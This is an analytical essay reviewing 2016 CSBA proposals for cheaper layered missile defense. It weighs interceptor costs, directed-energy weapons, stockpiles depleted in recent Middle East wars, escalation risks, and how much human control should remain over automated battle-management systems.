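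For Guam, Gunzinger and Clark add short-range missile launchers, six lasers, six howitzers, a railgun, a jammer and a microwave weapon. At the stated rates, these would provide more than 400 engagements in two minutes even without Patriot or THAAD, so the total of 393 is inconsistent with the inputs. Against cruise missiles, which they consider the largest gap in base defense, the new mixture saves only 4 percent of the cost because it relies partly on PAC-3 MSE interceptors at $5 million each.

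Rehberg and Gunzinger (2018), in *Air and Missile Defense at a Crossroads*, repeated the exercise for an imaginary base in Europe under a one-minute Russian salvo. Six Patriot launchers could engage 56 threats for $274 million. A mix of cheaper interceptors, howitzers, lasers, microwaves and armed aircraft could engage 214 for $77.6 million, which again excludes the cost of developing and buying the new systems. They left out railguns and jamming, and limited each microwave weapon to ten shots a minute, whereas the 2016 study assumed it could attack 36 targets at once.

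Lasers and microwaves account for 120 of those engagements and gun rounds for 30. Without them, the base would have 64 interceptors like those of Israel's David's Sling, at an assumed $700,000 each, and 16 air-launched missiles, at a notional $2 million each. Together these would allow 80 engagements for $77 million. Most of the saving therefore comes from cheaper interceptors, while weapons still in development provide most of the extra capacity. The comparison does not show whether a $700,000 interceptor could replace a Patriot against Russian ballistic missiles.

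### What the cost comparison leaves out

Comparing the price of an interceptor with the price of a missile ignores the value of the missile's target. Spending $7 million to keep a $3 million missile from disabling a $2 billion destroyer is a good bargain. Gunzinger and Clark recognize that the same logic applies to an attacker, who may gladly fire several salvos to hit one ship. They argue that price still matters because it limits how many interceptors a military can buy, and a defender who runs out loses the ship anyway.

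How much price matters depends on each side's budget. The Pentagon requested less than $3 billion for interceptors of all types in its 2017 budget of $524 billion. Doubling that amount would have added about half a percent to the total. A rich country can spend more to stop each missile than the missile cost and still outlast a poorer enemy. The United States would find this harder against China, and extra money would not help if factories could not deliver the interceptors in time.

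Intercepting missiles at shorter range also leaves less time to check whether the first shot worked, and checking saves interceptors. If each shot has a 70 percent chance of stopping a missile, a ship that fires once and fires again only after a miss uses an average of 1.3 interceptors per missile and stops 91 percent of them. A ship that fires two at once stops the same share but uses two interceptors per missile.

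The smaller missiles can more than make up for this. Four ESSMs fired in pairs can engage two incoming missiles, while one SM-2, fired with a check between shots, is enough for an average of only 0.77. Even if each ESSM succeeded just 44 percent of the time, firing all four would have a 90 percent chance of stopping one missile. The long-range layer is also less effective than it appears against sea-skimming missiles, because a ship's own radar cannot detect them until they are about ten miles away. But Gunzinger and Clark go too far in rejecting as false the claim that several layers are more robust than one. They concede that a nearer defense gets fewer shots at each missile, and they rely on faster battle management software to compensate.

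The horizon limits lasers even more. A subsonic missile covers the last ten miles in about 70 seconds, and one flying at three times the speed of sound takes about 18. If the missiles all arrived together, a laser that needs six seconds per target could engage eleven or twelve subsonic missiles or three of the faster ones. The 20 laser shots in the destroyer study require targets spread over two minutes. Water vapor weakens the beam, especially at sea, and a ship defending itself has to burn through the missile's hardened nose. Gunzinger and Clark therefore suggest putting lasers on aircraft, which have a longer line of sight through thinner air and can hit a missile's thin side. Weather affects microwaves less, but their wider beams can damage friendly electronics.

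### Lasers, railguns and guided rounds since 2016

In their summary, Gunzinger and Clark forecast lasers of 150 to 500 kilowatts within five years, but in their conclusion they forecast 150 to 300 kilowatts within five to ten years. Both forecasts assume adequate funding. They expected railguns and artillery with guided rounds in five to ten years. In *Air and Missile Defense at a Crossroads*, the slides for the 2018 study, Gunzinger and Rehberg thought 300-kilowatt lasers on the ground and 100- to 150-kilowatt lasers on aircraft were possible within five years.

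Gunzinger and Clark were roughly right about how powerful lasers would become, but too optimistic about turning them into weapons. In 2020 the Navy used a 150-kilowatt-class demonstrator on the USS Portland to disable a drone, and in 2022 Lockheed Martin delivered a 300-kilowatt demonstrator to the Pentagon. The laser the Navy installed on the destroyer USS Preble had a power of only about 60 kilowatts, well below what Gunzinger and Clark thought necessary against cruise missiles. The Air Force ended its gunship and fighter laser projects in 2024 without firing either weapon in flight, which removed the proposed means of hitting targets beyond the horizon.

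The Navy stopped work on its railgun in 2021. The 2016 proposal relied little on the railgun, which supplied only about 20 of the carrier group's 1,784 engagements. Gunzinger and Clark suggested the Navy might get more air defense for its money from other weapons. Work on guided gun rounds went better. In a 2020 test, one fired from a howitzer shot down a stand-in for a cruise missile, but the Army's 2024 plans did not call for a prototype battery until 2027.

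Microwave weapons had shown promise mainly against small drones. Rehberg and Gunzinger report that one called Phaser disabled or destroyed 33 drones in a 2017 Army exercise. Stopping a shielded cruise missile at a useful distance is much harder. The 2016 case studies assign microwaves as many engagements as jamming.

### The Red Sea and the wars with Iran

The Navy's defenses had their first long test against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the commander of its surface forces, said that in about 15 months ships had fired 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s, 160 rounds from five-inch guns, and 20 ESSMs and SM-3s combined. The SM-2s and SM-6s outnumbered the shorter-range ESSMs by at least ten to one. No Houthi weapon hit an American warship, but the attacks were spread over many months, unlike the concentrated salvos that Gunzinger and Clark feared.

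Iran launched much larger attacks. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* describes heavy American use of interceptors in the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 and raises particular concern about THAAD. The Pentagon's plans for 2026 nevertheless included only 37 new THAAD interceptors, according to CSIS's *The United States Is Set to Buy More THAAD Interceptors*.

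A larger war began on February 28, 2026. American stockpiles are classified, so the figures below are CSIS estimates. According to Fox News, CSIS based them on budget documents, past purchases and reported use. The figures for missiles fired cover the first 39 days. Those for the SM-3 and SM-6 come from the Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) gives the numbers remaining in late July, after fighting had resumed.

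| Interceptor | Before the war | Fired in the first 39 days | Left in late July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 759–827 |
| THAAD | 360–452 | 190–290 | 234–278 |
| SM-3 | 410 | up to 250 | no figure |
| SM-6 | 1,160 | up to 370 | no figure |

The estimates in the THAAD row vary because CSIS raised its figure for the prewar stock from 360 in April to about 400, as TWZ reported, and then to 452 in July. Army Times (2026) puts the decline at 38 percent, which matches the high end of the July range for the remaining stock; the low end would mean a 48 percent decline. The Patriot estimates are more consistent and show a loss of about two-thirds.

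In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park writes that interception rates were high and that, despite casualties and extensive damage to bases, American and allied operations did not slow. He warns that commanders may now have to take more risks with interceptions.

This supports the 2016 warning about running out of interceptors, but it supports the proposed remedy less strongly. Gunzinger and Clark class the PAC-3, the Patriot missile that destroys ballistic missiles, as a medium-range interceptor and include it in their proposed base defense. It still ran short because it is expensive and slow to build. Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, which lasers and ESSMs were always least able to stop. Cheaper weapons could still help by stopping drones and cruise missiles, leaving more Patriots for the targets that need them.

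Money is no longer the main limit on interceptor stocks. The Army asked for more than $20 billion for Patriot and THAAD missiles in its 2027 budget, about seven times what the whole Pentagon requested for interceptors ten years earlier, Responsible Statecraft reports. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the request includes 850 THAAD interceptors, and a PAC-3 MSE costs $3.9 million and takes about three and a half years to deliver. At that price, replacing the Patriots fired in the first 39 days would cost $4.1 billion to $5.6 billion, and an order placed in summer 2026 would arrive around the start of 2030.

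## Battle networks, attacks before launch and automated engagement

Besides shooting down missiles in flight, a defender can weaken a salvo by keeping the attacker from finding targets or by destroying launchers and bombers before they fire. Gunzinger and Clark recommend both, and they want computers to manage the defense against whatever the enemy still launches.

### Why distance makes the network decisive

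An attack fails if any step of the kill chain fails. If each of the six steps works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 53 percent of the time, and halving the reliability of any one step halves the reliability of the chain. Jamming a satellite link can spoil the aim of every missile that relies on it, whereas an interceptor stops one missile.

An attacker needs its battle network more when the target is farther away. In the 2015 report, Gunzinger and Clark accept that American aircraft flying from distant bases would need more targeting help from satellites, submarines and long-endurance drones. Sending updates to a large salvo in flight would also strain the command network, even without jamming.

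The 2016 report applies the same reasoning to China, whose long-range missiles depend on satellites, over-the-horizon radars, aircraft and ships, linked by radio and satellite. Gunzinger and Clark call such sensor networks the "Achilles' heel" of anti-access forces. They propose a "blinding campaign" of cyberattacks, jamming and physical strikes against them, which CSBA had set out in a 2010 study, *AirSea Battle*. But pulling American bombers back makes the United States more dependent on such networks too, and China could run a blinding campaign of its own.

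Under Watts's distinction between fixed and moving targets, blinding would do little to protect runways and ports. It would mainly protect ships at sea and aircraft that have recently moved to another airfield.

Ships are getting harder to hide. Clark (2017), in *Statement Before the Senate Armed Services Committee on Reshaping the Military*, warned about passive sensors, which detect a ship's radar and radio signals without transmitting. They are hard to find, and an enemy can scatter many of them across its own territory. Companies such as Planet Labs also sell satellite images, and switching off a ship's radar does not hide it from a camera. Clark recommends smoke, camouflage and decoys, which only have to make real and false targets look alike so that the enemy must fire at both or guess.

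Neither report estimates how effective blinding would be. The 2015 report treats combinations of attacks on the kill chain as beyond its scope, and the 2016 report sets aside most of their indirect effects for brevity. The calculations therefore largely omit what may be the most important part of the competition.

### Shooting the archers

Military planners call launchers and bombers "archers" and their missiles "arrows." Attacking the archers before they fire is "left of launch." During the Cold War, Soviet bombers could have launched more missiles than the Navy's ships could stop, so the Navy planned to intercept the bombers before they fired, under a concept called the Outer Air Battle.

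CSBA's chart of an attack on Guam shows why bombers and ground launchers pose such different problems. Guam is about 1,595 nautical miles from the Chinese mainland. China's KD-20 cruise missile can fly 1,190 miles, so a bomber must fly about 400 miles out to sea before it can fire at the island. An American F-15E has a combat radius of 685 miles, so it would need tankers or a base closer to China, such as one in Japan or the Philippines, to meet the bomber in time.

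The DF-26 ballistic missile can fly 2,160 nautical miles, so a truck could launch one at Guam from more than 500 miles inland. Stopping that truck would require stealth aircraft that can stay over China long enough to find and bomb it. American aircraft controlled the sky over Iraq in 1991 and still failed to catch its Scud launchers, which suggests that such a search could well fail.

### The incentive to strike first

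The serious objection to these plans is that they could help start the war they are meant to win. The ten-ship fleet from the discussion of Hughes's equation can stop 30 missiles. A salvo of 50 would disable every ship, but destroying 20 of those missiles on the ground would save the whole fleet. The American commander therefore has a strong reason to strike before the launch, which gives the Chinese commander an equally strong reason to launch first. In a crisis, both could decide that waiting is more dangerous than starting a war.

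Blinding China's battle network also risks nuclear escalation. The DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some of the satellites and command posts that direct conventional missiles might also serve nuclear forces. Chinese leaders who saw those systems under attack could conclude that the United States was trying to disarm China.

Breaking Defense's *47 Seconds From Hell* (2016) describes the blinding campaign as the first step of the strategy, taken before the enemy can launch. Gunzinger and Clark write of reducing the "size and frequency" of salvos, which could equally describe a campaign that begins after the enemy's first attack. They do not say which they mean, although the objection largely depends on it.

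The best reply, from Clark's testimony, is that forces able to blunt an attack at once make attacking less tempting. Without them, Russia could overrun the Baltic states, or China could devastate Taiwan, before American forces arrived from elsewhere. The United States would then have to either accept the result or counterattack and risk a great-power war in which it might look like the aggressor.

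This is persuasive for much of the 2016 proposal. Interceptors, concrete shelters and scattered airfields reduce what an enemy gains by firing first, and fighters can wait for bombers to approach. It is much less persuasive for blinding and for hunting launchers on land, because both lose value with each salvo the enemy fires. Clark also wants more American forces stationed close to the enemy, where they would be exposed to a surprise attack.

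### How a computer would run the defense

Once missiles are in the air, a battle management system tracks what the sensors detect, determines which missiles are dangerous and in what order to engage them, assigns a weapon or jammer to each, and checks the results. It then repeats the process for the remaining missiles and any new ones.

Matching defenses to threats is harder than it sounds. Suppose a ship has one interceptor and one jammer available against two incoming missiles, with these invented chances of success:

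| | Against missile A | Against missile B |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor | 70% | 90% |
| Jammer | 10% | 70% |

The ship stops an average of 1.4 missiles if it fires the interceptor at missile A and uses the jammer on B. An operator might naturally do the reverse, because the interceptor works best against B, but the ship would then stop an average of 1.0. With ten missiles and five kinds of defense, there are nearly ten million possible assignments, without counting choices about timing or ammunition.

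In 2016, the Navy's Aegis ship combat system and the Army's Patriot could already match weapons to targets and fire automatically. They followed rules that operators had entered in advance for recognizing each type of threat, deciding which to engage first and choosing what to use against it. Gunzinger and Clark argue that such systems cannot compensate for new tactics and struggle with threats they do not recognize. The systems also did not fully combine interceptors with jammers and beam weapons, and might not adjust when conditions made one defense more effective than another.

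They want software that works out the best response during the attack. Against the warhead of an anti-ship ballistic missile, for example, it might use railgun rounds at 30 to 40 nautical miles, interceptors at 10 to 30, and then jamming or beam weapons against the warhead's seeker. (This is still a layered defense, squeezed into a shorter distance, although they say that their approach gives up the redundancy of layers.)

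They call the technology a "surmountable challenge" and see culture as the bigger obstacle. As evidence of research progress, they cite a 2010 journal article on electronic warfare and a 1990 conference paper about a prototype expert system. They are probably right that computers can handle the matching, which is ordinary optimization. The difficulty is in the inputs, because the software needs data on what each object is and how likely each defense is to stop it, and nobody has good figures for a missile that no one has faced.

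### Forty seconds

The curve of the Earth limits how early a ship can see a low-flying missile. For heights in meters, the radar horizon in kilometers is roughly:

distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 meters up can detect a missile flying at 5 meters from about 27.6 kilometers (15 nautical miles) away. At Mach 2, the missile covers that distance in some 40 seconds. The 2016 report's charts use a rounder figure of ten miles.

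The crew has only part of that time to decide, because the interceptor has to fly out to meet the missile. The table assumes the interceptor also averages Mach 2. It compares a ship using its own radar with one that gets a track from an aircraft or another ship when the missile is 30 nautical miles away.

| Delay before firing | Interception distance, own radar | Interception distance, remote sensor |
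|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 nautical miles | 15 nautical miles |
| 10 seconds | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| 20 seconds | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| 30 seconds | 2.0 | 9.5 |

The outer half of the 10–30 mile defense needs sensors off the ship, since the ship's own radar cannot detect low-flying missiles that far away. The table suggests that the inner half needs them too, because even with no delay, a ship using its own radar intercepts the missile inside ten miles. An interceptor averaging Mach 3 would reach it only slightly farther out, at nine miles. Against fast sea-skimming missiles, nearly the whole scheme therefore depends on the battle network and on links that the enemy will try to jam.

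A remote sensor also lets the ship make a second interception farther away. If the ship takes ten seconds to fire and another five to see that its first interceptor has missed, the second meets the missile 5.7 miles out. If the ship had only its own radar, the second interception would come at 1.9 miles, where debris might still hit the ship.

Breaking Defense somewhat exaggerates the time pressure when it says a supersonic missile can cross the 10–40 mile band in under a minute. At Mach 2, a missile takes about 109 seconds to cover 40 nautical miles. Covering that distance in 60 seconds would require a speed of around Mach 3.6.

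### What would be left for people to decide

Gunzinger and Clark write that the new approach would "turn over decision making to machines," a sentence that also appeared in the draft Breaking Defense saw before publication. They also call it false to assume that people will manage these battles better than machines. They write that defenders should concentrate on setting up their systems and preparing for the next salvo instead of fighting the battle in real time.

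"Human control" of such a system can mean several things. If a person has to approve every shot and needs five seconds for each, one operator can approve eight in 40 seconds, and most of those would come too late for a distant interception. If the computer fires unless a supervisor stops it, no shot has to wait for approval. But the supervisor can examine only eight engagements in that time, so in a large attack the practical veto is to stop all firing. People can also set rules beforehand, which takes no time during the attack but requires them to anticipate what will happen. The 2016 proposal is closest to this last arrangement, and it leaves open whether anyone would also have a veto.

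The obvious test of the proposal is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot crews killed three allied airmen. Gunzinger and Clark do not mention the deaths in their discussion of battle management. On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the classification criteria were too broad, the Tornado's identification signal did not register, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On April 2, another battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

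Human approval gave the Tornado little protection because the crew relied on the computer to identify the object. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended more operator control, nearly the opposite of what Gunzinger and Clark proposed, but recognized that a heavy missile attack would call for automation.

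The board also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. A system that wrongly shot down one friendly flight in 10,000 would shoot down about four aircraft over that many sorties. The 2016 plan would make such errors harder to avoid because it puts fighter patrols, tankers, drones and laser-armed transports around the defenses, and many of them have to fly home through the defended zone.

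Experiments on automation suggest that a supervisor may not catch such errors. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. The subjects were students rather than missile crews, but the Patriot crews had been taught to trust the machine.

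Newer software may make mistakes harder to spot. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a targeting model trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another, and that operators cannot reliably notice in time. Gunzinger and Clark want software that can handle unfamiliar threats, but trained models are least dependable against such threats. Shawhan and Ward's *Revolutionizing the Art of Strike and Air Combat* (2022) describes an identification method, developed for long-range targeting, that reports its own uncertainty. Operators could not study that output for long in a 40-second engagement, but a rule could prevent firing when the uncertainty was too high.

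The case for automatic fire is strongest against the fastest missiles. No friendly aircraft flies at Mach 2 five meters above the sea, so a narrow rule for such targets carries little risk of killing a pilot. A subsonic cruise missile looks more like an aircraft, but it takes about 108 seconds to cover 15 miles, which gives a person more time to check. A system could fire by itself at some threats and wait for approval on others. The 2016 report claims in general terms that machines are better at battle management, without making this distinction.

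### Newer systems and the American rules

In 2020, a howitzer shot down a stand-in for a cruise missile as part of a larger Air Force trial of a network like the one the 2016 report called for. Mccurdy (2020), in *Air Force destroys surrogate cruise missile in hypervelocity projectile test*, reports that software using artificial intelligence helped detect the targets. The trial connected 35 military platforms and 30 locations. It showed that such a network could pass a target to an unusual weapon, a much easier task than sorting out dozens of missiles under jamming.

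The Army's IBCS, a command system that Gunzinger and Clark cited as a promising start, went into full-rate production in 2023. It lets a launcher fire on a track from another unit's radar, which helps with the horizon problem. By 2026 the software itself had become a policy issue. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes AI-enabled systems that combine sensor feeds, select targets and decide when and what to strike, and argues that the Pentagon should treat this software as a weapon system. By that reasoning, an ordinary interceptor could become part of an autonomous weapon when new software directs it.

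The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when it came out.

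The directive exempts some defenses against time-critical or saturation attacks from that review. The exemption covers local defense of staffed bases and of crewed ships or vehicles, provided that the targets are objects and that an operator can stop the engagement. A destroyer defending itself against a missile salvo clearly qualifies. A ship protecting another ship ten miles away, or a laser-armed aircraft hunting cruise missiles far from base, is harder to call local defense. If the crew is busy preparing for the next salvo, as the 2016 report suggests, it is also doubtful that anyone is supervising the current engagement.

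These rules may already have changed. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to tighten the definitions in it, because people often confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee vote that summer. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons.
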